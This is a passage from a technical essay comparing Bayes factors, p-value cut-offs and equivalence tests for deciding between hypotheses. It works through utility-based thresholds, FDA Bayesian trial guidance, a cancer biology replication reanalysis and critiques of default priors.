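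In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a lemma for two hypotheses without unknown parameters. The proof applies it to the averaged densities. Let f0(x) and f1(x) again be the densities of a data set under H0 and H1. Let R be the set of data sets with BF10 of at least c, and S the rejection set of any other rule with the same false-rejection rate.

1. Data sets in both R and S add equally to the power of both rules, so only those in one set and not the other matter.
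2. Because the false-rejection rates are equal, the part of R outside S and the part of S outside R have the same probability under H0. Call it q.
3. In the part of R outside S, f1(x) is at least c × f0(x), so this part has a probability of at least c × q under H1.
4. In the part of S outside R, f1(x) is below c × f0(x), so this part has a probability of at most c × q under H1.

R therefore has at least as much expected power as S. In the example with studies of two sizes, power averaged over the analysis prior is 87.4% for the Bayes factor rule and 86.7% for the p-value rule. The gain is only 0.7 percentage points, and the Bayes factor rule has less power at d = 0.05, so higher average power doesn't mean more power for every effect.

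A frequentist can use this result without believing the prior. Fowlie suggests treating the prior as a weight function that marks the effects for which the test should have most power. When n is fixed and the prior is symmetric around zero, the Bayes factor depends only on |z| and increases with it, so the ordinary two-sided test already has the highest expected power.

The weights don't matter when H0 is that d is zero or negative and H1 is that it is positive, because BF10 then rises with z under any prior. Fowlie uses this to rederive Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin's theorem that the same cut-off on z has the highest power at every positive effect. In two-sided tests, no rule has the highest power at every effect, because a rule that tests only for positive effects has more power when the effect is positive but almost never detects a negative one.

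The guarantee is weaker when H0 contains unknown quantities, such as the variation between people in the case study. The researcher then holds constant the false-rejection rate averaged over the prior for those quantities, and Fowlie notes that this average generally isn't a long-run error rate anyone could observe. *Fisher's Randomization Test* offers a way to avoid this problem in randomised experiments.

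*Fisher's Randomization Test for Causality with General Types of Treatments* (2025) uses the Bayes factor as the test statistic. The researcher computes it for the actual assignment of treatments, recomputes it for other assignments that the randomisation could have produced, and rejects H0 if the actual value is among the highest 5%. The false-rejection rate is then at most 5%, even if the model behind the Bayes factor is wrong.

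### Choosing the threshold by cost

Fowlie's result concerns the order of data sets and leaves the threshold open. To choose one, the researcher has to decide how bad each mistake is. Schad and colleagues illustrate this with the 498 simulated experiments from the case study. They assign a utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is, to each combination of truth and decision:

| Truth | Claim an effect | Make no claim |
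|---|---|---|
| H0 | −50 | 5 |
| Real effect | 10 | −5 |

Choosing the more probable hypothesis gave an average utility of 2.5. Claiming an effect only when BF10 was at least 10 raised the average to 3.56, because avoiding 23 false claims added more utility than losing 49 true claims removed. Schad and colleagues then tried other thresholds and found the highest average at 7, with no false claims and 52% power. With the same utilities, the case study's p-value rule averages about 3.6, or about 3.1 if its actual false-rejection rate is 5%.

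The best threshold can also be derived exactly. Let P be the posterior probability of H1. A claim has an expected utility of 10P − 50(1 − P), and no claim has −5P + 5(1 − P). The claim is better when

15P > 55(1 − P),

so the posterior odds of H1 must exceed 55/15, or about 3.7. The 55 is the difference between a correct non-claim and a false claim, and the 15 is the difference between a true claim and a miss. With equal prior odds, the posterior odds equal BF10, so the best threshold is 3.7. If only one effect in ten were real, it would be nine times as high, at 33.

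Monte Carlo error can easily explain why the simulation pointed to 7 instead. Only data sets with a BF10 between 3.7 and 7 affect the comparison of these two thresholds. By the approximation used for the case study, a simulation of this size should contain about ten such data sets with a real effect and two with no effect. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 3.7 would then gain 10 × 15 = 150 and lose 2 × 55 = 110. With a third null data set in this range, the loss would rise to 165, which exceeds the gain, and the simulation would point to 7. About a third of simulations contain three or more null data sets in this range.

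The expected difference in average utility between the two thresholds is about 0.09, with a standard error of about 0.19, so showing it clearly would take roughly 9,000 data sets. The choice also matters little here, since even a threshold of 10 lowers average utility by less than 0.2. When the Bayes factors are accurate and the utilities are known, the researcher should use the formula and reserve the simulation for estimating error rates.

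#### The costs behind conventional cut-offs

Schad and colleagues point out that conventional thresholds also imply unstated utilities. In the running example with even prior odds and n = 100, the Bayes factor matching p = .05 is 0.67, so deciding for H1 at p < .05 makes sense if a false claim is two-thirds as bad as a miss. With n = 10,000, the matching Bayes factor is 0.07, so a false claim would have to be only about a fifteenth as bad as a miss. Using p < .05 at both sample sizes therefore implies that false claims matter less in large studies, a view few researchers would endorse.

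With the utilities in the table, the best cut-off on p falls from .015 at n = 20 to .007 at n = 100, .002 at n = 1,000 and .0006 at n = 10,000. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* shows that, in general, the cut-off on z that minimises total risk grows like the square root of log n. If it grows faster, the researcher misses too many effects. Changing the utilities shifts the cut-off but not its growth rate.

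The table of utilities has no column for an inconclusive result, so it cannot justify a three-way rule. Suppose a correct decision costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 in either direction, and an inconclusive result costs c, which is less than one half. The researcher should then decide for a hypothesis only if the probability that it is false is below c. With even prior odds, this gives the thresholds k and 1/k, where

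k = (1 − c)/c.

A threshold of 3 implies that an inconclusive result is a quarter as bad as a wrong decision, and a threshold of 10 implies that it is one eleventh as bad. The higher threshold is easier to defend when collecting more data is cheap.

Stating the costs is difficult, and Schad and colleagues admit that their own numbers are rather arbitrary for basic research, where it is unclear how to measure the harm of a false published finding. They suggest that research communities could agree on utilities, which journals could then use to decide what to publish. Until then, they consider it reasonable to report the Bayes factor without making a decision.

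### Calibration in drug trials

Drug regulators can't leave the decision open, because they have to approve a drug or not. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is nonbinding draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that plan Bayesian trials. Such trials usually define success by a posterior probability rather than a Bayes factor. A trial succeeds if the posterior probability that the effect d exceeds a minimum a is greater than c. The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c.

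The first approach is to calibrate c to the false-rejection (type I error) rate. For a trial meant to show that a drug is better than its comparator, a is zero, and the company chooses c to keep the false-rejection rate across all the main outcomes within the limit used in ordinary trials, typically 2.5% for a one-sided test. The company can calculate c for simple designs but has to find it by simulation for complicated ones. The FDA considers this approach suitable when the company uses Bayesian methods to run a complex adaptive design, or when the prior includes no relevant earlier information.

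The second is to interpret the posterior probability directly. If it is 0.98, there is a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective, and the company and the FDA judge whether that is small enough. This requires a prior that accurately summarises what is known before the trial. The third is to weigh benefits and risks, for example by minimising the expected loss from approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one, as in the utility analysis above.

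The first two can give very different answers when the prior includes earlier trials. In the running example with n = 100, suppose earlier trials justify a normal prior with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. With c = 0.975, the new trial succeeds if z is above 0.77. If the drug does nothing, this happens 22% of the time. To bring that rate down to 2.5%, the company would have to raise c to 0.997, and the trial would then succeed only if z is above 1.96. That is the cut-off of an ordinary one-sided test with no prior, so after calibration the earlier evidence no longer affects the decision. The same happens with any other prior in this example, because the posterior probability of a positive effect always rises with z.

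The FDA says the usual criterion may not be appropriate when a trial borrows outside information, but the blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses some initial disappointment that calibration comes first in the list.

For trials without calibration, the FDA recommends other measures of performance, such as Bayesian power (the probability of success averaged over a prior) and the probability that a positive conclusion is correct (one minus the false discovery rate). Both depend on the design prior, so the FDA advises companies to simulate under several plausible priors, including pessimistic ones. In the example with z above 0.77, a design prior equal to the analysis prior would assign almost no probability to useless drugs, so neither measure would reflect the 22% false-rejection rate.

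## Why a fixed p-value cut-off cannot tell no evidence from evidence for the null

Moving the p-value cut-off changes how often a researcher rejects H0, but it doesn't help them interpret the results that remain non-significant. In the case study, these include the 13% of null data sets that the three-way Bayes factor rule classified as support for H0. A second p-value cut-off would not solve this, because the same p-value can be weak evidence for H0 in a small study and strong evidence in a large one.

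### The same p-value in small and large studies

Because z has the same distribution at every sample size if H0 is true, the false-rejection rate of the p-value rule always equals its cut-off. For any cut-off a between 0 and 1,

P(p ≤ a under H0) = a.

When H0 is true, the p-value has a uniform distribution. Half of all null data sets give a p-value above .5 and a tenth give one above .9, whether n is 5 or 5,000. *Analysis of Bayesian posterior significance and effect size indices* reports simulated t-tests with 10 to 100 people per group. When H0 was true, the p-values were uniform, while BF10 moved towards zero as the groups grew.

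A high p-value supports H0 only if it is less common under H1 than under H0. How much less common depends on the sample size n, because z has variance 1 + n under H1 and is therefore seldom near zero when n is large.

| n | p above .5 if H0 is true | p above .5 if d comes from the analysis prior | BF01 when p = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 21.7% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 50% | 5.4% | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1.7% | 25 |

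A researcher who knows only that p = .5 can't tell which row applies. The density of p under H0 is always 1, so BF10 in this example equals the density of p under H1. At p = .5, that density is 0.49 with 5 observations and 0.04 with 1,000. In large samples, BF01 at a fixed p-value grows with the square root of n, which also causes the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

*When Evidence and Significance Collide* (2022) points out that a non-significant result can even favour H1. In the running example, p = .06 with 10 observations gives a BF10 of 1.5.

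Hoekstra and colleagues' reanalysis of medical null results includes two trials with almost the same p-value but very different amounts of evidence for the null. The first tested whether removing the blood clot, in addition to the standard procedure for opening the artery, saves lives after a heart attack. Of 5,033 patients who had both, 347 died, compared with 351 of 5,030 who had only the standard procedure. The second tested whether adding a CT scan to a limited screening programme helps to find hidden cancers. Doctors missed 5 of 19 cancers with the scan and 4 of 14 without it. The p-values were .87 and .89, but BF01 was 77.7 for the first trial and only 2.7 for the second.

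Across all 43 null results, BF01 ranged from 2.4 to 561. The p-value explained only 8% of the variance in the logarithm of the Bayes factor, while sample size explained about half.

### Adding a second cut-off

Suppose a researcher rejects H0 when p is below .05, accepts it when p is above .5, and leaves the question open in between. This rule has three verdicts, like the Bayes factor rule, but how strongly accepting H0 supports H0 depends on the sample size. With 5 observations, the researcher accepts H0 in 50% of data sets if there is no effect and in 46% if the true effect is 0.2, so accepting H0 provides almost no evidence about an effect of that size. With 100 observations, the figures are 50% and 9%.

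In large samples, the rule classifies too many results as inconclusive. If H0 is true, p falls between .05 and .5 in 45% of data sets, regardless of sample size. With 1,000 observations, the rule classifies p = .2 as inconclusive, although the corresponding BF01 of 14 favors H0.

A different value for the second cut-off would have the same problem. To match a BF01 of at least 3, the cut-off has to move with the sample size:

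| n | p must be at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | .64 |
| 20 | .35 |
| 50 | .18 |
| 100 | .12 |
| 1,000 | .03 |

With 1,000 observations, even some significant results qualify.

Biel and Friedrich (2018), in *Why You Should Report Bayes Factors in Your Transcranial Brain Stimulation Studies*, also found by simulation that the p-value above which BF10 drops below 1/3 gets smaller as the sample grows. They simulated experiments in which 10 to 80 people perform a task with both real and sham brain stimulation, running each of 48 combinations of sample size and true effect 1,000 times. They analysed every data set with a one-sided t-test and a default Bayes factor. With 10 people, BF10 fell below 1/3 only when p was above about .45, while p-values of around .15 were enough with 80 people. The true effect changed how many data sets had p-values above this threshold, but not the threshold itself.

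### What power and sample size add

Defenders of significance tests can reply that a careful researcher considers a study's power as well as its p-value. If the power was high, a non-significant result should count against the effect the study was designed to find.

This is correct, and the strength of the evidence is easy to calculate. A non-significant result has a probability of .95 if H0 is true, and of 1 minus the power if the effect has a stated size. The result therefore favours H0 over that effect by a factor of

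.95 / (1 − power).

At the 5% level, a non-significant result is 4.75 times as probable under the null as under the alternative when power is 80%, and 19 times as probable when power is 95%. In the octreotide trial, which had only a 5% chance of detecting a worthwhile difference, the ratio is 1, so the lack of significance was no evidence against such a difference.

The factor applies only to the effect size used in the power calculation. In the running example, 52 observations give 95% power for an effect of 0.5 but only 30% for an effect of 0.2. The same non-significant result favours H0 by 19 to 1 over the larger effect and by 1.4 to 1 over the smaller one.

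It also treats all non-significant results alike. With 197 observations, power for an effect of 0.2 is 80%. A sample mean of 0.134 gives p = .06 and is closer to 0.2 than to zero. The data are 3.8 times as probable under an effect of 0.2 as under an effect of zero, yet the factor of 4.75 suggests moderate evidence for H0. Dienes makes the general point that a study's power is fixed before the data arrive, so it can't show which hypothesis the actual result fits better. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, a non-significant result can favour the planned effect over H0 whenever power is below 97.5%.

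One of Dienes's examples is a replication of a psychology experiment that had originally found an effect of 0.18. The replication had 85% power and found an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.056, giving p = .37. By the formula above, a non-significant result at this power favours H0 over the planned effect by 6.3 to 1. The actual estimate favours zero over exactly 0.18 by about 10 to 1. But he used an analysis prior that allowed any positive effect up to roughly twice the original, with small effects the most probable. With this prior, BF10 was 0.69, which is inconclusive. The replication was good evidence against an effect as large as the original, but not against a smaller one.

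Another reply is that a researcher can work out a Bayes factor from the p-value, the sample size and a prior, as in the approximation by Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers. So researchers lose the distinction between no evidence and evidence for H0 by comparing p with a fixed cut-off and ignoring everything else, not by using a p-value. *Statistical inference optimized with respect to the observed sample* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion from the uniform distribution, which is that nobody can interpret a p-value as a level of evidence without considering the sample size.

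Once the researcher also uses the sample size and states which effects would matter, a frequentist test can separate the two cases as well.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual roles of the hypotheses. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter in practice, then tries to reject all effects at least that large. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, introduced it to psychologists as a pair of one-sided tests.

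With a margin of m in the running example, the researcher tests two hypotheses at the 5% level:

- the effect is m or more, rejected if z − √n × m is below −1.645;
- the effect is −m or less, rejected if z + √n × m is above 1.645.

If the researcher can reject both, they declare the effect equivalent to zero for practical purposes. This happens when

|z| < √n × m − 1.645.

The two tests together give the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Running two tests doesn't raise the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence above 5%, because a true effect can lie beyond only one end of the margin, and only rejecting the hypothesis about that end would be a mistake.

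With n = 100 and a margin of 0.3, the researcher declares equivalence when |z| is below about 1.36. This happens 82% of the time if the true effect is zero and 5% of the time if it is 0.3. With n = 20, the cut-off for |z| is negative, so the researcher can never declare equivalence, even with a sample mean of exactly zero. The smallest sample that makes it possible is 31.

An equivalence test also uses a fixed cut-off of .05, but its p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the effect were as large as the margin. How surprising they would be depends on the sample size, so in this example equivalence requires an ordinary p-value above .63 with 50 observations but only above .18 with 100.

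Lakens distinguishes four outcomes when a researcher runs an equivalence test alongside the ordinary test:

- equivalent and not significantly different from zero;
- significantly different from zero and not equivalent;
- both significantly different from zero and equivalent, which means a real but negligible effect;
- neither, so the question remains open.

A non-significant result can mean either the first or the last outcome. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, illustrate both by comparing heart rate between two groups, with an equivalence margin of three beats per minute. A small sample with p = .28 showed neither a difference nor equivalence. In a larger sample, the difference was again not significant, but the equivalence test was.

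The table compares this pair of tests with the Bayes factor rule for n = 100, a margin of 0.3 and k = 3. At this sample size, no result can be both significant and equivalent.

| True effect | p below .05 | Neither test significant | Equivalent | BF10 at least 3 | Between | BF10 at most 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 13% | 82% | 1% | 11% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 20% | 63% | 5% | 24% | 71% |
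| 0.2 | 52% | 22% | 26% | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 65% | 28% | 8% |

The rates in the "equivalent" and "BF10 at most 1/3" columns are similar, but the conclusions differ. If the true effect is 0.1, declaring equivalence is correct because 0.1 is inside the margin, but deciding for H0 on the basis of the Bayes factor is wrong because under H0 the effect is exactly zero.

Equivalence tests require large samples when the margin is narrow. With a margin of 0.3 and a true effect of zero, the researcher in the running example needs 96 observations for an 80% chance of declaring equivalence. An ordinary test requires 88 for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.3. If the true effect is 0.1, the chance of declaring equivalence with 96 observations is only 61%. For comparisons between two groups, Lakens reports that 191 people per group are needed for a margin of 0.3 and 1,713 per group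 for a margin of 0.1.

### Choosing a margin or a prior

Both methods separate no evidence from evidence for the null because the researcher specifies what an effect would look like. An equivalence test requires a margin, while a Bayes factor requires a full distribution of effect sizes. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) stresses that the same data can count for or against H0 depending on the distribution chosen.

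Neither is easy to choose. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking which result would change clinical practice, or what smallest difference would still support the theory. Their example is a drug that halves the force of a muscle. If it does so by making the muscle more acidic, earlier work suggests that the pH should change by about 0.3. A researcher could set the margin at 0.1, and a result inside it would count against this explanation. Some fields have a fixed convention. For example, two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

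In psychology, theories seldom specify the smallest effect that would matter. Murphy and colleagues found that none of the 599 articles they examined did so. When a theory doesn't specify one, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to study. With 100 people per group, this gives a margin of about 0.41. But this margin depends on the budget, so a poorly funded team could call a fairly large effect negligible.

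Dienes thinks the smallest interesting effect is often the hardest part of H1 to specify, and prefers to base the prior on the size of effect that a theory predicts. Lakens sees an advantage in equivalence tests because researchers can run them without adopting a different philosophy of statistics. Which argument is stronger depends on the field. A doctor can often say what difference would matter to patients, while a psychologist repeating an earlier experiment may find it easier to say what size of effect to expect.

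At a fixed sample size, the choice of method can matter less than the choice of threshold. *re:Linde et al. (2021)* (2021), a reply to a simulation study, shows that researchers can calibrate Bayes factors and equivalence tests to give almost identical decisions for a given sample size and margin. In the running example with n = 100, declaring equivalence with a margin of 0.3 is the same as requiring a BF01 above about 4.

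The two methods again give different results when the sample size changes. With 20 observations and a sample mean of zero, BF01 is 4.6, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 can't establish equivalence. With 1,000 observations and a sample mean of 0.15, BF10 is about 2,400, yet the researcher can also declare equivalence. The results in the second case don't conflict, because the data show that the effect is almost certainly not zero and that it is smaller than 0.3.

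### Fifteen null results in cancer biology

The choice between these criteria made a large difference in the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated experiments from prominent papers. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) covers 50 experiments and 158 effects, 22 of which were null in the original papers. Under one of the project's criteria, a null effect replicated if the result was non-significant in both the original study and the replication. By this criterion, 11 of 15 null effects replicated.

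Pawel and colleagues object that researchers can almost always meet this criterion by running a tiny replication. If there is a real effect and both studies have only 20% power, both will be non-significant 64% of the time, compared with 90% if there is no effect. By contrast, if the true effect lies outside the margin, two equivalence tests at the 5% level will both succeed at most 0.25% of the time.

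Pawel and colleagues reanalysed the 15 pairs of studies with equivalence tests and Bayes factors. They used a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations for the equivalence tests, and a normal analysis prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for the Bayes factors.

| Criterion, required in both studies | Successes out of 15 |
|---|---|
| p above .05 | 11 |
| Equivalence at a margin of 0.74 | 4 |
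| BF01 above 3 | 1 |

None of the four equivalence successes was among the 11 successes by non-significance. Three came from a single paper with samples of 514 in the original and 1,153 in the replication. These studies were precise enough to rule out large effects, but also to detect small ones. All three replications had p-values below .0001, and their Bayes factors gave overwhelming evidence against an effect of exactly zero. The fourth success had a replication p-value of .02, so it also failed the non-significance criterion.

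Only a very wide margin or prior would have matched the original success rate. With any margin up to 1, fewer than half of the pairs passed the equivalence test, and matching the 11 successes would have required a margin above 2. With Bayes factors, it would have required a prior standard deviation of almost 20. Pawel and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the project had chosen its sample sizes to detect effects, and showing that an effect is absent usually takes more data.

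#### Two non-significant pairs

Two of the 11 pairs show how much non-significant results can differ. The original study in one pair, by Goetz and colleagues (2011), examined how the surrounding tissue affects tumours. *Replication Study* (Sheen, Fields and colleagues, 2019) repeated it by injecting mice with cancer cells, either alone or with one of two kinds of connective tissue cell. The tumours grew to a similar size in all three groups.

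The other pair began with Dawson and colleagues' 2011 study of a leukaemia drug. The drug was meant to suppress a gene called BCL2 in cells with a particular genetic fault. The null result came from other leukaemia cells, which served as a control.

| | Goetz, original | Goetz, replication | Dawson, original | Dawson, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 34 | 61 | 3 | 3 |
| Equivalence test, p | .06 | .04 | .75 | .88 |
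| BF01 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Both pairs met the non-significance criterion. The Goetz pair was the only one of the 15 with a BF01 above 3 in both studies, and it narrowly failed the equivalence test. In the Dawson pair, the Bayes factors were close to 1 and slightly favoured an effect. Pawel and colleagues describe the Goetz pair as evidence of absence and the Dawson pair as absence of evidence.

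However, the verdict on the Dawson pair depends on measuring effects in standard deviations. In the replication, *Replication Study* (Shan, Fung and colleagues, 2017) found that the drug halved BCL2 activity in the faulty cells, while activity in the control cells was 6% higher with the drug than without it. The three measurements were so close together that this 6% change amounted to about two standard deviations, far outside the margin of 0.74. The 90% confidence interval for the change runs from about 1% to 11%, so the replication would have passed the equivalence test if a biologist had decided in advance that changes of less than 20% don't matter. Three measurements are still very few, and the calculation is based on a normal distribution.

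#### When the two methods disagree

Pawel and colleagues also analysed four pairs of original and replication studies, taken from replication projects in psychology and experimental philosophy, for which the Bayes factor and the equivalence test gave opposite answers. In three pairs, both studies were non-significant and had a BF01 above 5, but the equivalence test failed with a margin of 0.2. The fourth pair passed the equivalence test, although its replication provided overwhelming evidence of a nonzero effect.

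Pawel and colleagues recommend using both methods. They consider it a mistake to ask which is better, since the equivalence test controls error rates and the Bayes factor measures evidence. But the strong support for H0 in these three pairs depends heavily on the prior. The effects were correlations on a transformed scale, and a prior standard deviation of 2 on that scale puts half the probability on correlations stronger than 0.87, which are very rare in psychology. In the smallest pair, with 28 people in each study, the Bayes factors in favour of H0 were 7.9 and 9.9. With a prior standard deviation of 0.3, which puts half the probability on correlations stronger than 0.2, they would be 1.5 and 1.8.

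## When a Bayes factor supports the null although there is an effect

With a wide analysis prior, the Bayes factor rule can support H0 despite a real effect, mostly when that effect is small. The mirror bound on misleading evidence limits this error only on average over the analysis prior.

### Small effects and a wide prior

In the running example with n = 100 and k = 3, the rate of false support falls from 71% at a true effect of 0.1 to 33% at 0.2 and 0.03% at 0.5.

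Suppose the true effect and the sample mean are both 0.1, so that z = 1. These data are 1.65 times as probable under an effect of 0.1 as under no effect. But H1's prior puts 76% of its probability on effects larger than 0.3 in either direction, and under each of those the data are less than a quarter as probable as under H0. H0 is false, but it predicts the data better than most of the effects that H1 allows, so averaging over the whole prior gives a BF01 of 6.1.

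The blog post *For a Type 1 error rate of 5%, accept H1* describes H1 in such a test as a stand-in for the researcher's real hypothesis, that the effect isn't zero. That hypothesis is too vague to test, so the researcher replaces it with a specific distribution that is itself false. A Bayes factor in favour of H0 means only that H0 fits the data better than the stand-in does.

Collecting more data can make this error more common at first. If the true effect is 0.1, the rule supports H0 in 61% of data sets with 20 observations and in 71% with 100. With 1,000 observations, it still does so in 16%.

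### What a narrower prior changes

A researcher who expects small effects can choose a smaller standard deviation for the analysis prior. If s is that standard deviation, the Bayes factor is

BF10 = (1 + ns²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × ns²/(1 + ns²)].

With n = 100, k = 3 and s = 0.3, the researcher decides for H0 if |z| is below 0.34 and for H1 if |z| is above 2.24. With s = 1, the cut-offs are 1.56 and 2.62.

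| True effect | H0, s = 1 | H0, s = 0.3 | H1, s = 1 | H1, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 27% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 17% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 4% | 27% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 0.4% | 65% | 78% |

The narrower prior nearly eliminates false support for H0 at an effect of 0.2, but it also eliminates most of the correct support. When there is no effect, 71% of the results are now inconclusive. The false-rejection rate also rises because a narrower prior makes the rule less conservative, as Jeon and De Boeck found.

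A decision for H0 is more trustworthy with the narrower prior. With that prior, the decision is about 7 times as probable when there is no effect as when the effect is 0.2, compared with 2.7 times for the wide prior. With either prior, the decision does little to distinguish no effect from an effect of 0.1, for which the ratios are 1.6 (narrower) and 1.2 (wide).

Which prior is better depends on how bad an inconclusive result is compared with a wrong decision. Suppose half of the data sets have no effect and half have an effect of 0.2. The wide prior then leads to the right decision in 57% of the data sets and the wrong one in 17%, while the narrow prior leads to the right decision in 34% and the wrong one in 3%. The narrow prior is better if an inconclusive result is less than about 37% as bad as a wrong decision. A threshold of 3 implies that it is 25% as bad, so a researcher who accepts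 that threshold should prefer the narrow prior here.

More data can restore the chance of supporting a true H0. With s = 0.3, the rule needs about 490 observations for this chance to reach 80%, compared with 44 for s = 1. With s = 0.3 and about 490 observations, the rule almost never supports H0 if the effect is 0.2, but it still does so 18% of the time if the effect is 0.1.

### The same failure in the default t-test

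The default Bayesian t-test has the same weakness. This is why about 25% of the Bayes factors falsely supported H0 in Lakens's simulation, which had 75 people per group and a true effect of 0.3. If there were no effect, the same test would support H0 roughly three-quarters of the time, so a result supporting H0 is only about three times as likely under no effect as under an effect of 0.3.

In the comments below the post, Lakens blamed the prior and recommended a better one. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 would remove the false support for H0, but it would not make this experiment informative, because no data from 75 people per group could then support H0. By the formula above, which treats the variance as known, BF10 could not fall below 0.48, and support for H0 requires a value below 1/3. The experiment would need at least 178 people per group to reach that.

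In *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects*, Simonsohn (2015) found that when the ordinary t-test has 50% power, the default Bayesian test wrongly supports H0 about 5% of the time for an effect of 0.64, but five times as often for an effect of 0.28. In the running example, also at 50% power, the rate of false support is 12% with 15 observations and a true effect of 0.51, 35% with 100 observations and an effect of 0.20, and 58% with 1,000 observations and an effect of 0.06. A researcher who plans for the same power at every effect size therefore makes this mistake more often when studying smaller effects.

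Simonsohn's real example is an experiment in which Facebook users saw pictures of friends who had voted. Voting rose by 0.39%, with p = .02, but the default Bayes factor favoured H0 by 35 to 1. With a prior suited to such small effects, the Bayes factor would favour H1, but not strongly, because no normal prior centred on zero gives a BF10 above 3.9 when p = .02.

Simonsohn showed a draft to three Bayesians. Andrew Gelman agreed entirely but wanted readers to know that much Bayesian work doesn't use Bayes factors. Jeff Rouder stressed that researchers don't know in advance whether an effect exists, so a comparison of methods must include cases with no effect. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers suggested that critics of the default prior propose their own. None of the three refuted Simonsohn's error rates, and his post was about the many researchers who never change the default prior.

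### Is the alternative hypothesis the theory?

Simonsohn (2019), in *If you think p-values are problematic, wait until you understand Bayes Factors*, argues that H1 usually doesn't represent the theory a researcher wants to test. A theory might predict that people guess a river is longer after seeing a high number, but not how much longer. To get an H1, the researcher looks up similar experiments about the height of doors, which found an average effect of 0.8. The river study then finds 0.24, with p < .0001. According to Simonsohn, the Bayes factor favours H0, but the study has refuted only the idea that the effect is about as large for rivers as for doors.

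He is right that H1 is more specific than the theory, but his example requires an extreme prior. With an estimate of 0.24 and p = .0001, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8 gives a BF10 of about 140 in favour of an effect. Even a prior centred on 0.8 gives a BF01 above 3 only if its standard deviation is below about 0.13. Such a prior almost rules out an effect of 0.24.

Simonsohn also objects that a Bayes factor can count against a theory when the theory's prediction comes true. In his example, an economist predicts that a higher minimum wage will raise unemployment by between 1% and 10%, and unemployment rises by 1%. The Bayes factor averages over the whole predicted range, most of which is well above 1%, so it can favour the null. Simonsohn changed the numbers in this example after Dienes pointed out that a sensible analysis of the original version would be inconclusive.

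Whether the Bayes factor supports the null depends on how precise the estimate is, which the example doesn't state. In the table, all effects between 1% and 10% are equally probable under H1.

| Standard error of the estimate | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 1% | BF01 = 4.4 |
| 0.5% | BF01 = 1.9 |
| 0.3% | BF10 = 11 |

H0 gets clear support only when the estimate is too imprecise to differ significantly from zero. With a precise estimate, the Bayes factor supports the economist's prediction. Simonsohn is wrong to make the stronger claim that the Bayes factor would always favour H0 over a prediction of anything from −50% to +50%. An estimate of 5% with a standard error of 1% gives a BF10 of about 6,700. A vague prediction lowers BF10, but strong data can still support H1.

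The usual defence is that a Bayes factor compares only the two stated hypotheses. Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, treat the prior as part of the hypothesis, so a different prior defines a different hypothesis and should give a different Bayes factor. This explains why results can differ between priors without being inconsistent, but it doesn't help a researcher whose theory predicts only the direction of an effect, because they still have to choose one H1 from many.

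Simonsohn suggests making H1 a single value, the smallest effect that would matter. If H1 is an effect of exactly 0.2 in the running example with n = 100, the rule supports H0 in 67% of data sets when H0 is true and in 6% when the effect is 0.2. This is a much better balance than either normal prior gave, partly because H1 now specifies the direction. But the false-rejection rate rises to 6%, and a smaller minimum effect requires far more data. With a minimum of 0.02, achieving the same error rates takes 10,000 observations.

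### Support from uninformative data

The next objection concerns studies too small to show anything. *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers* (Simonsohn, 2019) looks at the ten latest empirical papers in *Psychological Science* that mentioned Bayes factors. All ten used a default H1, and most seemed to use the Bayes factor to interpret a non-significant result as support for the null. Simonsohn reanalysed data from three of them.

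One experiment tested whether the direction of an object's tilt affected the errors 16 people made when pointing at it. The paper reported a BF01 of 4.2 as support for the null. But the confidence interval ran from −0.32 to 0.67, and the data were 1.3 times as probable under an effect of 0.2 as under no effect.

Another study tested whether young children return a favour. Each child could give a sticker to one of four characters, so by chance alone 25% would choose the one that had been kind to them. The observed rate was 28%, and the confidence interval excluded rates above 32%. The BF01 was about 5, nearly the same as in the first study, although this study had ruled out most effects of any interest. Simonsohn concludes that a reader can't tell from the Bayes factor whether the data are informative.

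Fields reaches a similar conclusion in *Bayes factors cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis* (2024). A default analysis can favour H0 even when the data are consistent with medium to large effects, so support for H0 over one particular H1 is not evidence that an effect is absent. Fields sees no advantage in Bayes factors over confidence intervals and equivalence tests. In the running example, with 20 observations and a sample mean of 0.1, BF01 is 4.2, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.54 and so includes a medium effect.

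However, an effect inside the interval can still fit the data much worse than zero does. These 20 observations are 4.5 times as probable under no effect as under an effect of 0.5, so they are moderate evidence against a medium effect. They are equally probable under no effect and under an effect of 0.2, so they are no evidence against a small effect. Fields is therefore right that a BF01 of 4.2 doesn't show that there is no effect, but it isn't meaningless.

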